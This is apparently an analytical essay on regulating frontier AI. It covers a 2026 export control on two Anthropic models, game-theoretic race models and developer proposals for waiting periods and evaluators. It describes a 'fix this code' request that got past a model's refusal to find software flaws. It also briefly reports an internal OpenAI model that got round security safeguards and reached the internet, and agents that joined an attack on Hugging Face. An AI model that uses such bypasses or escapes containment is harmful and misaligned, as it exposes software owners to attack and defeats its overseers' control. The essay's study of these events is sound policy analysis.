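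These results suggest that a class-wide ban can stop people from evading the law with trivial changes, and that some of the activity will then move elsewhere. But the comparison with AI fails in several ways. Fentanyl's relatives share a chemical structure that any competent laboratory can identify from a sample. AI models with dangerous abilities have no known common structure, and the police can't seize a sample of a model that never leaves a company's servers. A user can also change an AI model with a new tool or a few dollars' worth of training, whereas a drug stays the same after the chemist makes it.

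Regulators have far fewer producers to watch in AI than in drugs, because only a few companies can currently train a frontier model, while thousands of small producers can make drugs. But missing a single AI model could be much more harmful than missing a single drug. Each new drug harms the people who take it, so a law that removes nine out of ten analogues from the market prevents most of that harm. A single AI model could cause a catastrophe, and if the law misses an open-weight model, it can be on thousands of computers within a day.

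## What happened when the United States restricted two Claude models in June 2026?

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two most capable models. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American export control on a particular frontier model. Because the order restricted one company's models while its rivals' stayed on sale, it offers rare evidence about how selective regulation works.

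### From release to recall and back

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both are variants of one underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). These included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking attempts. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of organisations working on defensive cybersecurity.

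Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, soon found a way round some of Fable's safeguards and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day, according to *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026). At least five other companies contacted officials, according to *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026).

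At about 1 pm the next day, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, a source at the company told Axios. Anthropic kept them running. The government's letter arrived at 5.21 pm, and by about 10 pm users had lost access to Fable.

CNA reports that on 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some "trusted" American organisations. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic began restoring Fable worldwide on 1 July. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in exchange Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, work on standards for later models, and tell the government when it found people misusing its systems.

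### How a rule about foreigners shut out Americans

American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even inside the United States. Lawyers call this a "deemed export". The June order applied equally to a Canadian engineer at Anthropic's San Francisco office and a customer in Toronto.

The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available. Even checking its direct customers might not have been enough. Greenberg Traurig points out that many companies build Claude into their own software, which may send requests to a model on behalf of foreign employees or contractors.

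The government may have wanted this result. Officials had already tried to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable, according to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*. Trump's executive order of 2 June gave them only a voluntary review, whereas an export control was compulsory and immediate.

Nationality is a poor guide to who will misuse a model. If Anthropic had been able to check passports, American criminals could have kept using Fable while foreign hospitals lost it. The British MP Al Carns said hospitals in his country had been using the model (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*).

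### What Amazon found

Much of what the public knows about the bypass comes from Katie Moussouris, a security expert whom Anthropic asked to review Amazon's report. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) summarises her account. The researchers gave Fable code with known flaws and asked it to review the code for security issues, but it refused. When they asked it to "fix this code" instead, it wrote patches. A model has to find a flaw before it can patch it, so an attacker could use the same request to learn where a program is weak. The researchers then turned Fable's output into test scripts by hand.

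Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the result as a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. On 30 June the company added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. It said that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot.

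The government described a more serious problem. It said a trusted partner had found a way to give Fable the abilities of Mythos, and CNN learned that the partner was Amazon (Gold, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the administration had asked Dario Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

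Amazon's spokesperson said only that governments often seek the company's advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details. Nolan's sources say Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the cyber abilities of all frontier models, including those from other developers.

| Claim | Who makes it | Evidence in public |
|---|---|---|
| The Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from both models | Anthropic | A US official confirmed the order |
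| A simple request got round one of Fable's safeguards | Amazon's researchers | Anthropic and Moussouris agree |
| The bypass unlocked abilities as dangerous as those of Mythos | The government | No published finding; Anthropic denies it |
| Anthropic refused to fix the bypass | Sacks | His word; Anthropic says it saw only verbal evidence of a narrow problem |
| A group linked to China had already used the bypass | Unnamed sources quoted by Semafor | None; Anthropic says the White House never raised it |
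| The order was punishment for Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon | Some critics suspect it | The dispute is real; Sacks denies the connection |

Sacks and Anthropic could both be telling the truth, although Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, writes in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that they cannot. Amodei may have refused to withdraw the model because he had heard only weak evidence. A source familiar with the government's thinking gave Axios a similar account, complaining that Anthropic had dismissed the problem as isolated when it should have fixed it or paused access.

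Moussouris thought that nobody could meaningfully fix the bypass, and that trying would only make Fable worse for defenders. She was partly right. Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but the classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Blocked requests go to Claude Opus 4.8, which was able to find the same flaws when Anthropic tested it. If those tests are right, the fix that helped to end the order took very little capability away from attackers.

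### Did the order restrict the right models?

About 100 cybersecurity professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They argued that Mythos-class models were very good but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, and that taking the models away from defenders was dangerous. If they were right, the order was at least partly mistargeted, because it left similar systems unrestricted.

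The best independent evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. Before the order, AISI found that GPT-5.5 was among the strongest models it had tested on cyber tasks and only the second to complete one of its simulated attacks from start to finish, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. According to Krikorian, GPT-5.5 succeeded in two attempts out of ten, and Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, in three. With so few attempts, that difference could easily be due to chance.

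An administration official told Axios that no other model was a national security threat because none surpassed the level Mythos had set. The British results suggest that GPT-5.5 was very close to that level, and it stayed on sale throughout. They don't show that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos 5, which came out later. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws better than any other model.

Open-weight models were further behind, though they are harder to control. On 4 June, eight days before the order, AISI's Andrew Strait said they might be only five to seven months behind the leading systems (Figueiredo, 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*). In July, AISI published its measurements in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It gave models five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or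 breaking a code. It also had them attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| Open-weight model | Closed model with similar results | Gap between releases |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2, simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

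Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI thinks it may slightly underestimate open-weight models, because its testers didn't try to maximize their performance. But its simulated networks have no active defenders, so success there doesn't prove that a model could break into a well-protected company. AISI also warns that the gap can't be used to predict whether open-weight models will repeat the unusually large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

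So nobody could download an equivalent of Mythos in June. But the safeguards on the models that people could download barely slowed AISI's testers. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few tasks, and the testers got past the refusals by asking again. A fair comparison has to consider what an attacker could get from each system. A heavily restricted Fable might have been less useful to an attacker than a weaker model that does whatever its user asks.

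The order treated Fable and Mythos 5 alike, although Anthropic had released Fable to the public with strong safeguards and Mythos 5 to a few selected organisations with weaker ones. The government had good reason to worry about the underlying model, but the public evidence doesn't show that Amazon's bypass exposed the model's most dangerous abilities. This lack of evidence doesn't prove that Fable was safe. Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a "universal" jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour, and a government that waited for one might act too late.

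A published standard would help officials tell a minor bypass from a serious one. Anthropic has proposed scoring each bypass on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others can find it. "Fix this code" would score low on what it adds to existing tools, if Anthropic's tests are right, but high on how easily others can find it, since the phrase is now public. The scale is still a draft by companies it would apply to, and a regulator would need to check the scores independently.

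### What a delay is worth

In *The Anthropic “Fable” Saga Proves*, the security expert Bruce Schneier argues that the problem is the general rise in AI capabilities, not any one model. He expects other frontier models to be no more than a few months behind Fable and open-source models less than a year behind, so banning one model would only delay the problem. Much of a system's power also comes from its scaffolding, which he calls a "harness". He cites a company in Prague that used a smaller, cheaper model with a more sophisticated harness to reproduce the few Mythos abilities outsiders could verify.

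AISI's figures broadly support his estimate. The order lasted 18 days. If the lag stayed the same, a longer ban could have kept Mythos-level abilities from the public for only four to seven months after Anthropic reached them, even if every other closed developer had also held back. After that, anyone could have downloaded an open-weight model with those abilities and easily removed its safeguards.

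Schneier accepts that a delay might be useful if people used it to agree on what to do, but he thinks that would take worldwide cooperation and that no institution exists to organise it. A more modest use of the time is to repair software before attackers get better tools. Even a few extra months would matter because the backlog is large. Krikorian reports that by late May developers had patched 97, or about 6 per cent, of the 1,596 flaws Anthropic had disclosed across 281 open-source projects.

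The June order was a poor way to gain that time because it also took the models away from defenders. Organisations using Mythos 5 to find flaws lost access, and only some American ones got it back after two weeks. A rule that restricted the public version but let defenders keep theirs would have used the delay better. Anthropic had done something similar in April, when it offered Mythos Preview only to selected partners.

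### Did developers start hiding their best models?

The order gave developers a reason to be more secretive. A company that releases a powerful model may have to withdraw it at a few hours' notice, while one that keeps it internal can go on using it for research. Nolan reports that Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could discourage developers from being open with the government about their models.

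So far the visible evidence mostly suggests the opposite. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 government-approved companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Two White House offices had asked for the limit. It was the first time the government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

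Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's situation. OpenAI may still have felt pressure to cooperate, since the government had forced its main rival's best models offline two weeks earlier. One person familiar with the Anthropic order told Axios that it amounted to "a de-facto licensing regime". In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including cyber defenders. Sam Altman said he had no objection to extensive safety testing but disliked the government "picking the customers".

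The order probably does not explain all of this. OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for about a month, since before the action against Anthropic, and already thought it might have to stagger the release. But it had not expected the government to approve customers one by one. The Information notes that staggered releases weren't new, since Anthropic had released Mythos that way in April.

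Neither company held its model back for long. Anthropic started restoring Fable the day after the controls ended, and OpenAI's public launch followed about a week later, according to DW. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to work alongside government evaluators, and computing power for their tests. Both companies need customers, and a model that earns nothing is expensive to keep. A developer would be more tempted to hide a model that was worth more as a tool for building its successor than as a product, and outsiders would probably not know if one had done so.

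The restrictions on GPT-5.6 also did not cover a danger inside OpenAI. Two weeks later, agents running GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The attack began in OpenAI's test environment, so approving customers one by one could not have prevented it.

### From access to development

Anyone with an account could see that Fable was no longer available, so the government could easily tell whether Anthropic was obeying. A ban on training would be much harder to check, because the public doesn't use a model in training and wouldn't notice whether work on it had stopped. The June order is therefore little evidence of whether a government could enforce a ban on development.

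The episode is also weak evidence of how such a ban would affect progress. Anthropic said the directive covered access by foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Losing their help may have slowed the company's research, but its American staff could keep building the next model. And 18 days was too short to learn whether a longer restriction would let a rival pull ahead or drive researchers abroad.

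There were early signs that users might move to other AI systems. The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can cut it off. Other European politicians renewed their calls for "sovereign AI", meaning models and computing that their own countries control. If those countries build it, future American orders will reach fewer systems, but speeches made in the week of a shutdown are weak evidence that they will build it.

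*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) argues that the reversal showed how hard it was to maintain the restriction while similar capabilities were available elsewhere. But the government lifted the controls after Anthropic trained a new classifier and made a series of commitments, so officials could equally claim that the order had worked. Threatening a company's sales can win concessions even if it does little to limit access to a capability.

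Some of the order's faults came from how officials made the decision. Krikorian objects that there was no published threshold, no technical finding, no independent review and no way to contest the order. Anthropic raised similar objections, but it also said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law. The case is good evidence against recalling a model overnight on undisclosed grounds, but much weaker evidence against a law that requires officials to give reasons and allows an appeal.

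The Commerce Department has since restricted exports of advanced chips to data centres that provide large amounts of remote computing to Chinese companies, under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). The rule also repeals a 2025 control on the parameters of some advanced models. The administration had already said it would not enforce the 2025 rules, so the repeal doesn't show that it regretted the June order. Restricting chips can limit which models a foreign developer can train, whereas the June order only limited who could use two existing models.

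## How does secrecy between AI developers affect what should be regulated?

AI developers often know little more about a competitor's unreleased models than regulators do. In *People must remain in control of the future*, an OpenAI essay of 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, write that OpenAI makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rival laboratories follow comparable standards. A company in that position may skip safety work because it suspects its rivals have already skipped it, but it may also be more careful than it would be if it knew how close they were.

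### What developers hide

Developers guard their methods because a rival who learns them can catch up more easily. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares this to cycling, where a rider just behind the leader faces less wind. It estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow so closely. They learn from the leaders' outputs and publications, copy proven efficiency gains, and get some ideas through gossip or spying. By these estimates, following closely shortens the gap by about seven months, which gives leaders good reason to make it harder.

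AI developers also hide their progress, since revealing how good their next model is would show rivals how hard they need to push. Pachocki proposed basing limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI considers its perplexity scores commercially sensitive, although it has now decided to publish them over time. Rivals sometimes learn of a developer's progress only much later. According to Tech Trenches' sceptical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*, Dario Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead.

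Companies may also have reasons to hide their safety work, even though rivals could copy it without overtaking anyone. A detailed account of a safety test describes what the model can do, and it may embarrass the company. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds that the risk reports companies do publish often contain embarrassing or alarming admissions. A company that has cut corners has even more reason to keep its safety work secret.

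Developers also have reasons to publicize their safety work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warned that commercial incentives could cause a race to the bottom, and said Anthropic wanted to start a "race to the top" in which companies compete on safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that when someone joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies soon become more interested in the practice. Hiring can spread a practice this way only if outsiders know about it.

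Not knowing a rival's position can increase or reduce safety. Suppose a company is deciding whether to spend another month testing a model. If it thinks its nearest rival is two weeks behind, it could lose first place by waiting, but if it thinks the rival is six months behind, it has time to test. When the true gap is six months and the company wrongly guesses two weeks, secrecy leads it to skip tests it had time to run. If it makes the opposite mistake, it runs the tests and secrecy has made everyone safer. Economists and computer scientists have modeled such races to find which effect is stronger, and they disagree.

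### A race in which skipping safety saves time

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models two firms racing through a series of development rounds to win a large prize. A firm that follows safety procedures pays a small cost in each round and moves at normal speed. A firm that ignores them pays nothing and moves s times as fast, so with s = 1.5 it needs 67 rounds to finish a race that takes a safe firm 100. But it has a probability p of a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned. The firms also share some income from their products in each round, and an unsafe firm loses its share in any round when it is caught.

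A firm can be always safe, always unsafe, or conditionally safe, which means that it starts out safe and then copies whatever its rival did in the previous round. Firms tend to imitate others that are doing better, with occasional mistakes, rather than calculate which strategy is best. Han and colleagues work out which strategy becomes most common in a population of 100 firms.

In the main example of a short race, the prize is worth 10,000 and takes 100 rounds to reach at normal speed. Products earn only 4 per round, so the following table leaves that income out. If both firms are safe, they share the prize and each earns 50 per round. If both are unsafe, they also share it but reach it in two-thirds of the time, so each earns 75 per round before accounting for the risk of disaster. An unsafe firm racing a safe one gets the whole prize, worth 150 per round before accounting for the same risk.

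| Chance of disaster if unsafe | Each firm's payoff if both are safe | Each firm's payoff if both are unsafe | Unsafe firm's payoff against a safe one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 60 | 120 |
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 60 |
| 90% | 50 | 7.5 | 15 |

At a 60 per cent risk, each firm's payoff is 50 if both follow safety procedures and 30 if neither does. But a firm that expects its rival to follow them can get 60 by skipping them, and one that expects its rival to skip them would get almost nothing by following them. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so a rule that made both firms follow the procedures would leave both better off.

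Two conditions mark the limits of this range. Firms do better if everyone is safe when 50 is more than 75 × (1 − p), which for any speed works out as:

p > 1 − 1/s

Safe behaviour spreads without a rule only if it also earns more on average against an equal mix of safe and unsafe rivals. A safe firm earns 50 against one kind and about 0 against the other, while an unsafe firm earns 150 × (1 − p) and 75 × (1 − p). The condition is therefore:

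p > 1 − 1/(3s)

With s = 1.5, the limits are 33 and 78 per cent. Between them, firms race unsafely even though a safety rule would make them all better off. Above 78 per cent, the danger already makes firms careful, so a rule adds nothing. Below 33 per cent, a rule lowers welfare, which Han and colleagues define as the firms' average payoff. At a 20 per cent risk, it would cut each firm's payoff from 60 to 50. When five firms race instead of two, the range in which a rule helps widens to between 33 and 94 per cent, because it takes only one unsafe firm to win.

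The conditional strategy doesn't move either limit in a short race, because the unsafe firm gets ahead in the first round and its rival responds too late to win the prize. In a very long race, the prize matters much less than everyday income, and conditional firms have time to respond. If unsafe firms have a 10 per cent chance of getting caught in each round, safe behaviour among conditional firms tends to prevail once the risk of disaster passes about 25 per cent. At risks below about 50 per cent, however, the firms would earn more if they were all unsafe, so Han and colleagues suggest that a regulator in a slow race may need to encourage risk-taking.

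This strategy requires firms to know what their rivals did in the last round. Han and colleagues assume they do, but real developers keep much of their safety work private. A company willing to be as careful as its rivals can't match their precautions if it can't see them.

### What the regulator doesn't know

A regulator who can't observe the risk of disaster doesn't know whether a safety rule would help, do nothing or lower the firms' payoffs, but can still decide using the average of the possible risks, weighted by their likelihood. Suppose the regulator thinks the risk is equally likely to be 20 or 60 per cent. Without a rule, each firm would race unsafely and earn 60 in the first case and 30 in the second, an average of 45. With a rule, it would earn 50 either way. The rule is better on average because the average risk, 40 per cent, is above the limit of 33 per cent. If the two possibilities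 were 20 and 40 per cent, the average risk would be 30 per cent and the firms would do better without the rule.

The regulator also needs to know how much time firms save by skipping safety, which only the firms can measure. If unsafe firms are 1.2 times as fast as safe ones, a rule helps when the risk is between 17 and 72 per cent. If they are three times as fast, the range is 67 to 89 per cent. Even a regulator who is sure that the risk is 50 per cent would need to know the speed difference before deciding. Developers have a reason to exaggerate how much safety work slows them down, since a higher figure makes the rule look worse.

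These limits count only gains and losses to the firms, not to the public. Han and colleagues also tried a version in which a disaster hurts the safe rival, and the limits for a short race stayed the same. But suppose the public lost as much in a disaster as two unsafe firms stood to gain. The unsafe race would then be better overall only if the risk were below 17 per cent, not 33. If the public lost ten times as much, the limit would fall to about 3 per cent. For the kind of catastrophe that worries supporters of the Sanders bill, the range of risk in which a safety rule does harm would almost disappear.

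The model is therefore a poor argument against safety rules for frontier AI, though it is a reasonable warning about rules for ordinary products, where the firm itself suffers most of the damage. It also assumes that a rule makes firms safe. If some firms could secretly ignore the rule, the honest ones would end up like the safe firm that earns almost nothing.

### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

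Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman argued in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) that developers could raise the risk of disaster by telling one another as much as possible. In their model, each team has a level of capability and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1, where less safety means more speed. The team with the highest capability minus safety always wins. If it chose a safety level of 0.9, the chance of disaster is 10 per cent.

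Take two bitter rivals, each of which cares as little for the other's success as for a disaster, and suppose each one's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2. The risk then depends on what they know:

| What each team knows | Average chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Neither team's capability | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 33% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 42% |

A team that knows neither side's capability has no reason to think it is behind, and in this example giving up safety isn't worth the small improvement in its chance of winning. Once each team knows its own capability, a weak one gives up safety to keep a chance of winning. When both capabilities are public, the stronger team's lead limits how safe it can be. It can be completely safe if it leads by 1 or more, but if it leads by 0.1, it has to cut its safety level to 0.1, and the chance of disaster is 90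 per cent.

These results depend on how much capability matters compared with safety. If capabilities ranged only from 0 to 1, the three figures would be 50, 67 and 67 per cent. All the extra danger would come from teams learning about themselves, and learning about their rivals would make no difference on average. Real companies already know a good deal about their own models, so the effect of learning about rivals is the one that matters for policy. In both examples, that effect is the smaller of the two.

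*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) is more favourable to openness. Rivals who learn that they are close compete harder, while rivals who learn that they are far apart can relax. In most versions of the model the second effect was stronger, so making capabilities public reduced the risk of disaster.

The difference comes mainly from each model's rule for who wins. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, the team in front always wins, so two teams that know they are level will give up almost all their safety for a slight lead. In Emery-Xu, Park and Trager's model, a lead improves a team's chances but doesn't guarantee victory, so teams have less reason to give up safety for a small lead. They found that races are usually more dangerous when small leads matter a lot.

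The AI industry has some features of each model. Several companies can sell good AI systems at once, which makes a small lead less important, but if AI could soon build its own successors, a small lead might grow very quickly. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei thinks the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In the models above, openness helps when rivals discover a large gap between them, so publishing progress might do little to calm this race. OpenAI's decision to publish its perplexity scores could help outsiders judge the pace of AI, but it will also show competitors how close they are.

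What developers reveal matters as much as how much they reveal. Both of these later models deal with information about capability, while the conditional firms in Han and colleagues' model respond to how safely their rivals behave. A company that learned its rival was doing a month of safety tests would have less reason to skip its own, even if it knew nothing about the rival's next AI system. This is a good argument for requiring companies to disclose their safety practices to one another before requiring them to disclose their progress.

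### The developer who defects in secret

One argument against a ban is that it rewards whoever breaks it. If every honest developer stops and one secretly continues, that one has no competition. A rule requiring developers to share their work would supposedly put a defector at a disadvantage, because the defector would have to work alone while everyone else advanced together.

Suppose five equally good developers each make one unit of progress a month that nobody else would have made, and one of them defects for a year.

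| Rule | Honest developers' progress | Defector's progress | Defector's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Sharing, and the others exclude the defector | 48 | 12 | −36 |
| Sharing, and the others don't know about the defector | 48 | 60 | 12 |

The argument is right about a developer who openly refuses to share, provided that the others can keep their work from leaking. But a secret defector would still be in the group, so it could contribute minor findings, hide its best ones and use everything the others shared. Its lead would be the same as under the ban, but the most advanced system in the world would be five times further along. In practice, developers duplicate a lot of one another's work, so the shared total would be smaller, but the defector would still have all of it.

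A ban might slow the defector more than the table indicates, because a defector that had been trailing other developers would have nothing new to copy from them. The effect would be smaller if the defector were already in the lead.

The worry about bans still has some merit, because if a developer broke one, nobody else would have a comparable system to defend against theirs. Compulsory sharing would leave honest developers only slightly behind a defector. That is an advantage if the main danger is that one company gets far ahead. But if the danger is that someone builds a system nobody can control, sharing brings everyone closer to building one, including the defector.

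Sharing safety methods avoids much of this problem. If a company finds a better way to detect deception in a model, its rivals can use the method without necessarily building a more powerful model. Some safety methods still help rivals compete, since a technique that makes a model follow instructions reliably also makes it a better product. Even so, a legislature that wants developers to cooperate could start with safety methods and incident reports, where a developer that uses others' information without sharing its own would gain least.

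### What the companies proposed in November 2026

Neither Amodei nor Altman proposed sharing methods. Amodei called a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but said companies needed to slow down. He set out five principles for a federal law that would apply to all frontier developers.

Under the first, a company would have to assess the risks whenever it began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and make serious incidents public. Under the second, government agencies or organisations they license would test the models, and the government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable. The third would give independent evaluators inside each company roughly the same access as employees.

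The fourth principle is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, quotes Amodei's proposal for a waiting period of "perhaps 60 to 90 days" before a company could use a significantly better model to improve the capabilities of future ones. A qualified agency could make the wait much longer. The fifth principle would let the government stop the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety and security. Amodei also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and doesn't want companies to be shielded from lawsuits because they complied.

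These principles would cover several things that rivals now hide from one another. A company considering a new training run would know that its competitors also had to assess the risks first, and that they couldn't immediately use their newest model to develop the next one. Being able to do that is one of the strongest reasons to hurry. But the rules would reassure the company only if it believed its competitors were obeying them. That would be hard to check, because the waiting period applies to internal use, which leaves few traces outside a company.

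Anthropic has adopted some of this voluntarily. It delayed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its parameters, and it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by then. It has also stopped the general release of new frontier models for now, and will try a 14-day waiting period before a model that advances the frontier can help improve the capabilities of later ones. Safety and security research is exempt. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the pause let the company move staff to security work, and that it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that the company moved dozens of technical staff and is moving more than 100 others,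 while smaller research projects continue.

Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, which models the pace of AI development, has estimated how much time these measures would buy:

| Measure | Delay before AI can fully automate AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

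Lifland calculates that the six-week training delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues during the delay and much of the progress happens anyway. He thinks this estimate is slightly too low. All of these figures are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty. The figures for the longer wait are also generous, because they are based on applying it to every small improvement in a model, while Amodei's wait would apply only to significantly more capable models. Lifland welcomes the waiting period but thinks the world needs many years of slower progress. He would rather pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a deal with China.

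A delay in training can be useful even if it hardly changes when dangerous AI arrives. Developers can use the time to make the model harder to steal and to fix flaws, and those improvements last after the delay ends. The estimates suggest, though, that regulating how companies use their best models internally would slow progress more than regulating when they start a training run.

Altman and Brockman's essay is less detailed and has a more unusual aim, which is to limit how much smarter than people a superintelligence can become. They argue that people could lose control of even a system that shares human goals if they no longer understood what it was doing. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Developers would also have to show adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control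 Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI would base the thresholds on perplexity and other evaluations. Altman called the limits "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot.

The proposals are weakest in their details. Business Standard points out that there is no agreed measure of how far a system may exceed human abilities before it should be restricted, and no common method for deciding whether a model can safely help train its successor. Amodei's waiting period needs fewer such judgements, since an inspector would mainly check dates and uses. But someone would still have to decide which models were significantly better and which research counted as safety work.

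### Evaluators inside the companies

Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for the training it delayed, or will see that training begin in January. Anthropic also decides when its safety work is good enough. Some evidence for the delay comes from the documents for its share sale, filed on 26 October, which told investors that Anthropic had put off pre-training a new model for more than a month. A false statement there could have legal consequences, but investors can't tell from the filing whether the company is obeying its 14-day rule.

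Embedded evaluators could check what an AI company is doing, because they work inside it and can see training schedules, internal models and safety tests as they happen. Anthropic agreed in October to an assessment by METR, and OpenAI has similarly committed to letting evaluators in. The White House accord that AI companies signed in September also encouraged the practice.

An evaluator trusted by two competing companies could also tell each that the other was doing its safety tests and keeping to its waiting period, without revealing how the other's models worked or how advanced they were. Conditional firms could then respond to their rivals' safety behaviour, while the information that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman worried about would stay private. Each company would still have to trust the evaluator not to reveal its secrets.

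According to thezvi, the leading AI companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, because even a company acting in good faith has intellectual property to protect. He also doubts risk reports, since a company could write them to satisfy the law without revealing much about how it actually works. He says Anthropic already has one safety framework for California's law and another that it really uses. An evaluator who can compare the two would be more useful than either document. A law that compels access would therefore need to specify which records a company may withhold, or the exceptions could grow to cover the evidence that matters.

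### Who pays for a pause, and who gains

In September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models so it could work on safety and security. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that it did so after an internal model got round security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. OpenAI says the pause had a "real competitive cost". The phrase gives no figure, and outsiders would find it hard to calculate one because they don't know what OpenAI would have trained otherwise. Rivals kept going during this period, and Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. Google says the last of them ranks first on an index of coding agents.

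The delay has not yet visibly hurt Anthropic. The company released new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading, so the delay affected a future model and not the products it was selling. Its shares rose about 7 per cent on the morning of the announcement. Tech Trenches takes this as a sign that investors didn't expect a six-week delay to hurt the company, although index funds also had to buy the shares that day. Amodei considers the delay "very substantial" in such a close race. If he is right, the harm will show up in 2027, when rivals may have a better model first.

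The companies' request for common rules makes sense on either account, since a company that pauses along with its rivals doesn't fall behind them. Critics are suspicious of the request for the same reason. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that companies with many lawyers would write the rules and then use them to keep others out. He also objects that Amodei discusses controlling AI at length but never mentions controlling the officials who could shut it down.

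The objection is much stronger against some of the principles than others. Compulsory testing and risk assessments have fixed costs, which rich companies can afford more easily. A government power to block models could also favour companies with friends in office. But the waiting period would hold back the leader most, because the company with the best model has the most to gain from using it straight away to build the next one.

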